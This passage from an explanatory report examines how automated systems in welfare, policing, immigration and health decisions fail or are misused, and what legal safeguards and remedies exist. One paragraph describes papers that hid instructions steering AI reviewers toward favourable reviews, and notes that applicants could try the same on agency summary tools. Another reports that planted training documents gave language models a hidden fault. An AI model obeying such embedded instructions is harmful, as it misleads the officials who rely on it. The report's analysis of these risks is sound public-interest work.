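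If a single system handles all 100,000 claims and has the same 5% chance of containing the same mistake, the average harm is still 1,000 people. An agency that looks only at the average will think the two arrangements equally safe, but the single system has a 95% chance of harming nobody and a 5% chance of harming 20,000 people.

Appeals offices and phone lines can cope with a steady, low number of mistakes but not with a sudden surge. Calls to HMRC about the suspensions rose from 14 in the second week to 3,205 in the last week of October. A shared error is also harder to spot. If five caseworkers out of 100 refuse far more claims than their colleagues, a manager can see it in the monthly figures, but when a single system handles every claim, there is nothing to compare it with. A claimant who tries again the next month is also assessed by the same rule.

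One advantage of shared errors is that an agency can often correct them together. HMRC could restore thousands of payments with one check against employment records, while 100 caseworkers who had each misunderstood something different would have to reopen their files one by one. The harm from a shared error therefore depends heavily on how long it lasts and how fast new cases arrive.

According to HMRC's weekly figures, it opened only about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks, and parents had a month to answer. If it had kept that pace until it had studied the replies, it might have found the problem after affecting only a tenth as many families. Instead it sped up from mid-September. By mid-October it knew that something was wrong, but it opened another 9,839 enquiries in the two weeks from 13 October, about two fifths of the total. At the final error rate, HMRC cut off roughly 3,000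 eligible families in each of those weeks.

### What simple rules teach about AI

Robodebt's mistake could be explained in one sentence and exposed by a single payslip, yet it took more than four years to stop. A learned model's mistake may lie in the interaction of hundreds of weights, where neither a claimant nor a tribunal can identify it, so agencies could overlook it for even longer. The lessons about skipped checks and presumed guilt apply to any software, because they concern what officials do with its output.

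The error rates of these fixed-rule systems, such as Michigan's 93%, don't show how often a machine-learning model would be wrong. A model might have done better than the fixed rules. It could have learned from the British pilot that a flight record means little when the parent has a current employer. Officials could measure the model that screens British benefit advances, described earlier, against a random control group, but none of the three systems here seems to have had one.

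But a model could also have learned the agency's errors, the same risk as with Allegheny County's foster placement records. Michigan recorded people who didn't answer a questionnaire as fraudsters, so a model trained on those records would have learned to treat not answering as a sign of fraud.

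## How can these systems be misused on purpose?

The officials behind the failures in Australia, Michigan and Britain were trying to recover or protect public money. Someone who wants to do harm can use the same databases, flags and automatic letters. People in charge decide whom a system is used to find, insiders have access to its records, and outsiders control what they submit to it.

| Who acts | Misuse | Evidence |
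|---|---|---|
| Those in charge | Choose a group and look for grounds to act against its members | Documented in practice |
| Those in charge | Fill a quota | Documented for arrests; argued to be possible for score thresholds |
| Those in charge | Use a score as a pretext for a decision already made | Argued to be possible, and hard to prove |
| Insiders | Search records for private ends | Documented in practice |
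| Insiders | Alter records | Documented in practice |
| Outsiders | Submit evidence forged with AI | Documented in fraud generally; frequency unknown |
| Outsiders | Write documents that steer a language model | Documented in academic peer review; argued to be possible in public decisions |
| Outsiders | Corrupt training data | Shown in tests |

### The policing platform in Xinjiang

Xinjiang, in north-west China, is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Its police began posting procurement notices for the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) in August 2016, according to Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Fuels Crackdown in Minority Region* (2018). The platform gathers data on individuals from sources including cameras, checkpoints, Wi-Fi sensors and officials' home visits. When it flags someone, an official goes to question them and records whether they seem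 suspicious. Some of these people end up in "political education" camps, which held up to a million people by credible estimates.

A German security firm reverse-engineered a late-2017 copy of the officials' phone app for Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The app prompted officials to investigate people who used an unusual amount of electricity, bought petrol for a car registered to someone else, or had a phone that dropped off the network. It listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. People could also come under suspicion because a relative had a new phone number. Much of the system seemed to run on simple if-then rules, as Michigan's did, so mass detention may not have needed advanced AI, though the researchers couldn't examine the central system.

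Most of these criteria don't mention religion or ethnicity, but some criteria in other tools did. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, found that administrators in Xinjiang often used 100-point scores, with deductions for growing a beard, being 15 to 55 years old or being Uyghur. *Hardwired Repression* (2026), by the research group C4ADS, also lists signs of ethnic identity among the triggers for surveillance.

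The Xinjiang government told the Associated Press that it uses surveillance to fight terrorism and crime, respects people's legal rights and doesn't target any ethnicity. A deduction for being Uyghur contradicts the claim about ethnicity. Xinjiang had suffered violence, including a market bombing in 2014, but Human Rights Watch found that many of the behaviours the app flagged had no clear link to terrorism.

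A secret bulletin shows what happened to people after a system flagged them. It is one of the China Cables, leaked files that ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, published in 2019 after experts judged them authentic. The Xinjiang Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) reports that the platform named 24,412 suspicious people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them (64%) to "education and training" and criminally detained another 706. They put 2,096 under surveillance and listed 5,508 as people they temporarily could not detain. If these categories don't overlap, they cover all but 419 people, so officials cleared fewer than 2%.

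The Irish Times' *China Cables* reports that officials considered almost everyone the system flagged fit for detention or internment. That is true only if the 5,508 are included, which brings the share to 90%. Some of them probably couldn't be found, since the bulletin reports problems with flagged people who had moved away or died. But even the lower figure, 67%, is very high for criteria as loose as electricity use, so either the platform was remarkably accurate or the officials' review didn't really test its flags.

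The individual cases support the second explanation. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. The platform flagged one woman for "links to sensitive countries" after she received four calls from a foreign number, which was her sister's. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10% of the detentions, without alleging that any of these people had committed or planned violence. About four in five of them were on the list because of something a relative had done or allegedly done. Courts and prosecutors don't seem to have taken part.

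An official who worked with the platform told the group that arrest quotas came later in the campaign. Officials then "began to arrest people randomly", including drunks and people who argued with neighbours, and accused them of extremism. One interview can't show how common this was, but the practice would help explain why review cleared so few people.

A quota can also cause a good risk score to flag mostly innocent people. Suppose an agency investigates the 200 people whose risk is above 60%, and 140 of them are true cases. A minister then demands 1,000 investigations. The agency lowers the threshold, and the extra 800 people have an average risk of 15%, so 120 of them are true cases. The model hasn't changed and nobody has ordered the agency to pursue innocent people, but the share of correct flags falls from 70% to 26%, and the number of innocent people under investigation rises from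 60 to 740.

### Student visas in the United States

On 6 March 2025 the news outlet Axios reported that the US State Department was launching a programme called "Catch and Revoke". The department planned to have AI search student visa holders' social media for sympathy with Hamas after its October 2023 attack on Israel, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported State Department plans to use AI to revoke visas of students* (2025). The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association sued, alleging that the government used AI to flag criticism of Israel and then arrested people or revoked their visas (Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, 2025).

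The trial revealed a more manual process. *Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio* (2026), a ruling in a related case by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, summarises the findings. In March 2025 a team at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) received about 5,000 names to review. At least three quarters of the leads came from Canary Mission, an anonymously run website that profiles people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. Analysts wrote reports on fewer than 250 people (under 5%) and sent them to the Homeland Security and State departments, where officials approved action in nearly every case. The trial judge called the review "essentially frictionless". The reports on the arrested students didn't rely on violence or material support for terrorist groups.

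No AI tool appears in this account. AI may have supplied some of the other leads, or prompted revocations that didn't begin with one of these reports. Duke Law puts the reported revocations in the first half of 2025 at more than 300, more than the number of reports. But the finding that the government targeted people for their opinions doesn't depend on whether AI was used. The website's list determined whose files officials would open, as a selection system does elsewhere.

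The government presents the revocations as a decision about who may be a guest in the country. The State Department's spokesman, Tommy Pigott, said it had no obligation to admit foreigners who commit acts of antisemitic or pro-terrorist hate or incite violence (Kreighbaum, 2025, *Trump's Student Deportation Policy Ruled Unconstitutional*). Few people would object to revoking a visa for inciting violence, but the trial produced no evidence that officials had treated the students' speech as incitement. The official who wrote the recommendations to the Secretary of State had never received guidance on what counts as antisemitism.

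In September 2025 the trial judge ruled that the policy violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In January 2026 he ordered the government to stop arresting, detaining and deporting members of the two associations for pro-Palestinian advocacy, according to AAUP's *Landmark Ruling Blocks Ideological Deportation Policy Targeting Pro-Palestine Scholars* (2026). The order doesn't protect other students. For members, courts must presume that immigration enforcement is retribution unless the government presents clear evidence to the contrary, according to AIP's *International students and freedom of speech, 2*. The California ruling of 28 August 2026 went further, holding that two provisions of immigration law are themselves unconstitutional when the government uses them against protected speech.

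Another lawsuit concerns students whose visas the government revoked because their names produced hits in the NCIC, the FBI's crime database. A hit is a match and doesn't by itself show a conviction. The government argued that the case was moot because ICE had reversed its policy of terminating these students' records in SEVIS, the federal database of foreign students. Judge Saris disagreed because ICE could resume the terminations and the State Department hadn't restored the visas, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal*. Her decision of 20 March 2026 lets the main claims proceed but doesn't settle whether the policy was lawful. The National Immigration Project (2026), one of the groups behind the suit, welcomed the decision.

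### Officials who could refuse

Persecuting thousands of people usually takes many officials, and any of them may refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. Suppose each official who receives an unlawful order has a 2% chance of refusing openly, whatever the others do. Among 100 officials, the chance that at least one refuses is about 87%. If five technicians can carry out the same order by changing a setting, that chance falls to about 10%.

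Real officials don't decide independently, because a government can frighten all of them at once or choose them for their loyalty. The Xinjiang app recorded officials' locations and scored their performance. Failing to meet the campaign's demands could be dangerous, especially for officials from ethnic minorities, because the authorities also detained officials they thought disloyal. In the American case, having many people in the chain didn't provide a check. The judge credited the subordinates with good intentions and professionalism, but he saw virtually no evidence that any of them had seriously questioned whether political speech could count as support for terrorism.

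Officials can also resist quietly. The Xinjiang official and colleagues later rarely marked anyone as suspicious, the official told Human Rights Watch. When the platform lost track of a villager, they asked whether he had been working in the fields, and if he said yes, they reported that all was well. The official wasn't sure whether they did this out of conscience or tiredness. They could not have cleared villagers this way if the system had acted on its own flags.

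The counter-argument is that automated systems keep records that can expose abuse. Much of what outsiders know about the platform comes from its own records. The bulletin gave the number of detainees by category, and the Aksu list gave the length of the sister's calls in seconds and a phone number that researchers could call. ICIJ (2026) reports on academic research finding that journalism, advocacy and scholarship pushed China to dismantle parts of the camp system. But an extensive detention system remains, according to *New Research Exposes China's Evolving Uyghur Genocide Strategy* (2026), the advocacy group Campaign for Uyghurs' summary of a Financial Times investigation.

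This is a strong argument for keeping logs but a weak one for replacing officials. Someone inside Xinjiang had to risk passing the Aksu list to a journalist. If a free court can order an agency to hand over its logs, they may expose an abuse without a leak. Otherwise, the logs mainly help superiors find officials who have been too lenient.

### Payment from savings

Financial incentives can make decisions more harmful even if nobody intends harm. WISeR, the six-state Medicare programme mentioned at the start, began on 1 January 2026. Its contractors review treatment requests with the help of AI and receive a share of the money Medicare saves.

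When Medicare's agency announced the programme, it said that licensed clinicians, not machines, would make the final decision to refuse a request. It also excluded emergency care and said it would adjust the contractors' pay for quality. The Contrarian's opinion piece *The Algorithm Said No* argues that such a system profits from refusals, and that the human decision-maker becomes a clerk who rubber-stamps the machine's answer.

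The incentive to refuse wrongly is hard to remove. Suppose a treatment costs $5,000 and the contractor keeps 10%, or $500, whenever a refusal stands, whether or not it was correct. If patients get one in ten wrongful refusals overturned, and the contractor only loses its fee in those cases, a wrongful refusal still earns it $450 on average. To make wrongful refusals unprofitable, Medicare would have to charge the contractor more than $4,500 for each one overturned, nine times the fee. A clinician's signature helps only if the clinician has time to examine the request and doesn't suffer for approving it.

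Defenders of this payment rule can point out that Medicare traditionally pays doctors for each treatment, which creates a bias too, because a doctor may earn more by recommending an operation that the patient doesn't need. Refusing that operation can spare the patient pain as well as save money. The critics' case is also incomplete, because the harms described in *The Algorithm Said No* come from older eligibility, fraud and home-care systems and don't show what this payment rule does. Counting successful appeals would miss everyone who gave up, so a fair test would have independent doctors recheck a random sample of refusals and approvals, and compare the errors with those of reviewers paid a fixed fee.

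### Insiders and outsiders

Insiders can misuse a system even when the policy behind it is lawful. In 2016 the Associated Press reported that police officers across the United States had searched confidential databases for information on romantic partners, neighbours and journalists. Such searches reveal more when agencies link more records. Bribed clerks also altered licence and immigration records long before AI. A false entry can now change a risk score too, and the official who reads the score may never see the entry. The Xinjiang officials who reported that all was well probably also recorded things they hadn't checked, although this protected people.

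Outsiders can use AI to forge a payslip or a doctor's letter. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that criminals' use of AI-generated content for fraud and scams is well documented, but that systematic data on its frequency are limited. This gap in the data matters for honest applicants too, because if forgeries are rare, most of the documents that a detector flags will probably be genuine, for the same reason that most of the overpayment flags in the earlier example were wrong.

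A document can also contain text meant to influence the language model that processes it. Models receive both instructions and evidence as text, and don't always distinguish between them. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding 17 academic papers that contained instructions for AI reviewers to give favourable reviews. An applicant could try something similar with an agency's summary tool, and a caseworker who read only the summary might not notice.

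Corrupting a model's training data takes more preparation. In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could give language models of several sizes a hidden fault. The fault only made the models produce gibberish, and they were much smaller than the leading ones, so the test doesn't show that anyone could steer a benefits decision this way. The problem is simpler when an agency retrains a model on its own past decisions, because the model learns from undetected fraudulent claims that such claims are honest.

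### Telling misuse from incompetence

Suppose a benefits agency's system begins to flag people in one district at three times the usual rate. The agency may have lowered the threshold there because it hired more reviewers. A faulty data feed may have made residents' earnings look wrong. Or a minister may be punishing the district for voting against him. In each case residents receive the same letter and the agency publishes the same statistics, so an outsider can't tell which explanation is true.

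A dated log of threshold changes would help if it recorded who made each change, why, and to whom it applied. Reviewers could then distinguish a lower threshold for the whole country after a round of hiring, which looks innocent, from a lower threshold for one district shortly before an election, which needs an explanation.

Written instructions can show what officials wanted. The Xinjiang bulletin reported to superiors that some of the people it flagged had died, moved away or had their identity papers used by others. An agency that wanted accuracy might have paused to fix its data, but the bulletin described people who were hard to check as "risks within risks", and a handwritten note on it ordered officials to intensify their examinations.

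How officials responded to warnings shows when a mistake stopped being honest. Britain's tax authority briefly went on suspending child benefit after it knew something was wrong, but changed its procedure within weeks. Some Australian officials ignored advice about whether Robodebt was legal, which is closer to misuse even if they meant no harm. The judge in the American visa case held that senior officials' apparent indifference to what the law allowed was no defence.

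People who deliberately misuse a system may also avoid writing anything down. The American government had no written policy of deporting people for their opinions, so the judge had to infer one. He relied on officials' public statements, their use of anonymous lists of protesters, and the near-universal approval of the names that investigators referred. He could infer the policy because witnesses testified over nine days and the court admitted 250 exhibits. Someone who loses a benefit worth a few hundred dollars is unlikely to get a trial like that, so she depends much more on the agency having kept its logs.

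## What does the law require, and can a citizen challenge the result?

Few citizens can bring a case like the one against the American visa revocations, so most have to rely on ordinary rights. To use them, a claimant needs to know that a machine took part, learn why the decision went against her, and reach someone with the power to change it. She may also need the agency to delay enforcing the decision while she challenges it, because she could be unable to pay her rent before a ruling restores her payments.

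### When does the law treat a decision as the machine's?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises. The last exception matters most here because it allows a parliament to authorise a benefits agency to decide by computer, as long as the law includes suitable safeguards.

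Because the law covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, agencies could easily avoid it by having a clerk approve whatever the computer proposes. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. A woman in Germany had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company, supplied a poor score. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave only an outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the duty to explain would fall only on the lender, which couldn't explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

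The same reasoning applies to a contractor that sells fraud scores to a benefits agency. It is less certain how far it applies when caseworkers read a score produced by their own agency. A claimant would also have to show that the caseworkers relied heavily on the score, and the agency holds the best evidence of this, such as how often caseworkers depart from it.

Britain has instead loosened its rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general ban on automated decisions with permission to automate most significant decisions, provided that people can learn about the decision, respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These rules took effect in February 2026. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The Act improves one definition, because a decision now counts as solely automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement, but ministers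 can make regulations about what is meaningful. Under the current wording, a court could reasonably find that the tax staff who suspended child benefit based on flight records alone weren't meaningfully involved.

Canada avoids much of this dispute because its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a 2019 government policy, covers federal systems that assist an official as well as those that replace one.

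### When do the AI Act's duties reach public services?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also covers systems that only assist. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including decisions on public benefits, asylum claims and some police and court work. The duties for these uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The new date covers migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. For AI in regulated products, the date is August 2028.

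Many systems already in use will have longer to comply. If an agency starts using a system before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, the deadline is 2 August 2030. Components of certain large EU databases have until the end of 2030, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows. A benefits agency that introduces a fraud model in November 2027 could have 32 months longer than one that introduces the same model a month later.

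The Act's right to an explanation, Article 86, has formally applied since August 2026, because it isn't in any of the three sections of the Act that the Omnibus postponed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so a citizen who relied on Article 86 today would probably fail.

The Act also has lasting gaps. Its definition of AI probably excludes software that only follows rules written by people, such as Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system. The GDPR doesn't have this gap, because Article 22 covers automated processing of any kind. An agency can also argue that a tool that only prepares an assessment, such as an interview summariser, isn't high-risk, unless the tool profiles people.

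### Knowing that a machine was used

A claimant needs to know that a score exists before she can ask for an explanation of it. The GDPR and the British Act require agencies to tell people about significant decisions that are solely automated, but if a caseworker reads a score and then genuinely decides, neither law requires the agency to mention the score in its decision. Article 26 of the AI Act will fill much of this gap by requiring agencies to inform people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them, with separate rules for law enforcement. Canada's directive requires notice before the decision for all but the least serious uses.

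American federal rules on notifying people about AI decisions have weakened. In 2024 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them. The memorandum that replaced those rules in April 2025 does not require this. The federal inventory lists each agency's systems but not the people they scored.

### Getting reasons a citizen can use

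The leading European ruling on explanations, C-203/22 of February 2025, arose when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had found her a poor risk. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result may meet that requirement, but just giving her a complex formula does not.

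This kind of explanation works well when the error is in a recorded fact. If a benefits agency tells a claimant that its system would not have flagged her without the £400 of wages recorded for May, and she earned nothing in May, she knows what to dispute. It works less well when the error is an omission. The asylum-seeking teacher in the earlier example lost her case because a summary left out her months on her aunt's farm. She needed to see the summary next to the transcript to discover this, because even an accurate account of how language models summarise interviews wouldn't have told her.

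Article 86 will entitle people to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The explanation of the main elements could help the teacher more, since it would have to include the conflicting dates.

Courts have disagreed about trade secrets. In C-203/22, the company had to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which would weigh the secret against the customer's rights. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted more secrecy in a case with more at stake. Eric Loomis had received a six-year prison term after the sentencing court considered his high COMPAS risk scores. He argued that he couldn't test their accuracy because the developer kept secret how it weighted the inputs. The Supreme Court replied that he could check the answers and public records used to produce the scores.

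That would let a defendant correct a wrong conviction date, but not find out whether the formula gave his age too much weight. The court did require the scores to come with a written warning to judges that, among other things, the method is secret, the scores describe groups, and some studies have questioned whether they rate minority offenders too harshly. The warning may make a careful judge more cautious, but it gives the defendant no information he could use to dispute his own score.

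### Reaching someone who can change the result

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the output. Under Article 26, agencies must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 27 requires public bodies, before first using a system, to assess whom it could harm and set out how they will handle complaints. The Omnibus lets them reuse parts of their data protection assessment for this.

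These duties address known reasons why reviewers fail, but they are mainly for a regulator to enforce. A citizen may complain to the regulator, but these articles do not entitle her to speak to the person who oversees the system.

Article 14 is stricter about remote facial identification. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can waive this rule for police and border work, which could remove the protection where it matters most. Even where the rule applies, the second check may be no more independent than the witness's check in Detroit.

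The 2025 American memorandum requires agencies to provide human oversight of high-impact AI and, when appropriate, a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI, unless they granted themselves a waiver. The requirements apply only if the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision, so an agency can use a nominal signature to argue that they don't apply. Because the memorandum is an instruction to agencies, a citizen normally can't sue to enforce it.

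Canada's directive sorts systems into four levels by how lasting their effects are, from brief and reversible to irreversible, and requires a human to make the final decision at the two highest levels. This is a sensible way to choose which cases deserve an official's time, but it doesn't ensure that the official uses that time well. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man denied a work permit objected that immigration officials had used Chinook, software that assembles applicants' information. The Federal Court answered that an officer had made the decision, and that the question was whether the decision was reasonable, whether or not AI had played a part.

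That approach has some merit, since a court can strike down a bad decision without understanding the software. But a refusal can look reasonable on the record when the software has left something out of it. *Loomis* has a similar weakness. Under that ruling, judges must not let a risk score determine the sentence and must give other reasons for it, but a judge who was swayed by the score can still cite the seriousness of the crime.

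### South Africa's relief grant

In South Africa, nobody signed off on the vetting for the Social Relief of Distress grant, which began in May 2020 and pays R370 (about US$23) a month to adults who can't support themselves. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared much of the system behind the grant invalid. The judge, Twala (2025), describes in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* how the system worked.

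From April 2022 people could apply for the grant only online. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checked applicants against government records, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. It also had their banks check how much money had come into their accounts that month. If the total exceeded R624, the income limit from August 2022, SASSA refused the grant. When the government records and the bank check gave different results, SASSA used the bank's.

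Suppose a woman with no income receives R700 from her sister to pay for their mother's funeral. The bank check counts the R700 as income and she loses the grant. She can appeal online within 90 days, but the rules bar evidence she didn't supply with her application, and the application has no place to upload a funeral bill. The tribunal therefore sees the R700 without any explanation of what it was for.

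The government defended the checks as protection against fraud in a scheme with millions of recipients, and called the bank check the most reliable test of income available. Twala agreed that such a scheme needs safeguards and that SASSA could ask applicants about gifts and other support. But both sides accepted that the databases were out of date, and Twala called it absurd to expect applicants to update the government's own records. He found the bank check unreasonable because it ignored why money had arrived and whose it was. He held that "income" means money that someone receives regularly from work, business or investments.

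The judge based his ruling on the constitutional rights to equality and social assistance, not on a special rule about automated decisions. He ordered the government to accept applications at SASSA's offices, allow new evidence on appeal, and draw up a plan to raise the grant and the income limit. He also concluded that the government intended the barriers to keep eligible people out and save money. It had budgeted for 10.5 million recipients, although it estimated that 18.3 million people were poor enough to qualify.

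The scale of the vetting errors is uncertain. The campaigners cited a 2021 report suggesting that the checks then in use wrongly rejected 35% of eligible claimants, or 4.5 million of 13 million. That figure was inferred from the age of the data and turnover in the job market, not from a count of individual cases.

Social grant approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, mostly because fewer people applied. Applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, so the approval rate stayed at about 69%. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), a legal scholar's commentary, attributes the fall in successful applicants to the digital process, but the computer didn't refuse a higher share of applications. People may not have applied because they couldn't get online or because the income limit had dropped to R350.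 A right of appeal doesn't help those who couldn't apply.

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026. The government warned that expanding the grant as Twala had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year (GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*). The judges asked whether online applications unfairly shut out people without phones or digital skills. Treasury also argues that Twala wrongly treated the grant as a general measure against poverty (GroundUp's *SRD grant increase is “simply unaffordable” says Treasury*). In late November the court had still not ruled (allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*).

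The orders about the size of the grant and the finding of a hidden motive seem most at risk, because they involve the national budget and the government's intentions. The finding about appeals looks safer, since the government conceded in the High Court that the appeal process was too narrow.

### Stopping the harm before the appeal

An appeal normally suspends a South African court order, so the government could keep its rules while the case continued. Someone wrongly refused throughout the 22 months between the High Court's ruling and late November 2026 would have missed R8,140. Even if the state eventually pays her arrears, the money will come too late to feed her during those months. Twala similarly said that letting applicants submit new evidence in individual appeals would help, but that the delay would still hurt them.

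The strongest protection against this kind of harm comes from *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a US Supreme Court case about welfare payments that did not involve computers. New York City could stop a recipient's payments after seven days' notice and a chance to object in writing, and offered a full hearing only afterwards. The court held that the city must hold a hearing before it stopped payments, because an eligible family might have nothing to live on while it waited. At that hearing, recipients could speak, question the witnesses against them and hear the evidence.

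The court accepted that the state would lose money on people who turned out to be ineligible. Suppose an agency wants to stop payments of $300 a month to 1,000 people, 300 of whom are in fact eligible, and hearings take two months. Paying everyone until the hearing gives $420,000 to ineligible people, while stopping first withholds $180,000 from eligible ones. Stopping first is cheaper, but it does more harm if withholding a dollar from an eligible family is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as paying a dollar in error, which is easy to believe when the family could lose its home.

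The same court limited *Goldberg* in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), when it let the government stop disability benefits before a hearing, partly because those benefits don't depend on financial need. It has also not settled whether first-time applicants have the same right as existing recipients. A hearing helps only people who know about it, which was a problem with Michigan's online questionnaires.

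The other regimes mostly give people a way to contest a decision without pausing it.

| Regime | If an official merely signs | While a challenge is pending |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Can still count as automated | No general pause |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties still apply, from December 2027 at the earliest | No general pause |
| UK data protection law | Counts as automated unless the official's involvement was meaningful | No general pause |
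| US Constitution (*Goldberg*) | The right to a hearing is unaffected | Need-based welfare continues until the hearing |
| US federal AI memorandum | The agency may argue that the output wasn't the principal basis | No general pause |
| Canada's directive | Still applies, because the system assisted | No general pause |

National law sometimes puts a decision on hold while a citizen challenges it. In Germany an objection usually has this effect, but the law makes an exception for many decisions to cut the basic benefit for jobseekers, who are least able to wait. In Britain a claimant can generally appeal against a decision to end a benefit but not against a decision to suspend it. The parents whose child benefit stopped because of flight records therefore had no ordinary appeal when they needed the money.

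The law is more cautious about some other irreversible harms. The European Court of Human Rights has held that when deportation carries a real risk of torture, a challenge must automatically halt it. Child protection laws often let officials remove a child in an emergency but require a court hearing within days. But a pause or a quick hearing isn't enough if the judge sees only what the first official saw. The teacher could stay in the country during her appeal and lose again because nobody read the transcript.

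Appeals also leave most errors uncorrected when few people file them. Nobody had appealed any of the fraud findings that Michigan reversed in its final review. For some decisions, any appeal comes too late. If a court wrongly jails a defendant for 30 days before trial and the appeal takes 60, he will have served all 30 days even if he wins.

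## Which safeguards reduce irreversible harm?

An appeal can't give back the 30 days a wrongly jailed defendant has already served, so agencies also need safeguards that apply earlier. The table sorts the main ones by when they apply. Researchers have tested few of them on real decisions about citizens.

| When it acts | Safeguard | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Ask whether to build the system at all | Argument |
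| Before use | Require the machine to be better than people | Argument, based on research into attention |
| Before use | Pilot with randomised access | Field trials |
| At the decision | Send selected cases to a human | Laboratory and simulation |
| At the decision | Record a judgement before seeing the score | Laboratory |
| At the decision | Check the source documents | Field records, but no trial |
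| At the decision | Plant test cases | Laboratory |
| After the decision | Hold the harmful step until a challenge is heard | Argument and past failures |
| After the decision | Sample unflagged cases | Argument, with some use in the field |
| After the decision | Stop at a preset error rate | Argument and past failures |

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker screens the application and may pass it to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city official quoted in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model meant to replace the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more faulty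 applications, and projected that this would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits. It did not use gender, nationality or age. The city first ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Investigative journalists later obtained the code and the results. Their analysis, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, found that the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one.

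The city measured bias by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch applicants, so by this measure it was biased against non-Dutch applicants. But it would have been equally reasonable to measure the share of flags that were wrong, which was 40% for Dutch applicants and 33% for non-Dutch applicants, and this would have shown a bias against Dutch applicants.

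The city reweighted the training data to remove the bias it had found. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation and more weight to those whose applications had not. It did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap in wrongful flags almost disappeared on the old applications.

In 2023 the city tried the new model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, reversing the earlier gap, and women 22% more often than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that investigations increased while the chance of finding a faulty application barely changed. The threshold for flagging was probably too low, because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Raising it would have reduced the number of flags, but the low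 threshold does not explain the new bias.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The city's own research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, describes the results more favourably. It reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

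These accounts are hard to reconcile because the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, according to Lighthouse Reports. The city could have compared the two methods directly if it had left a random half of the applications to caseworkers.

The pilot was also small for measuring bias. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. The number for women is 22% higher, but a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time even if the model treated men and women alike. If the model wrongly flagged three times as many people, the same percentage gap would be hard to attribute to chance.

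Smart Check shows that careful testing can stop a doubtful system early. The city spent roughly €535,000 and stopped before the model came into routine use. But caseworkers then resumed screening applicants, and the city's own analysis had found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times.

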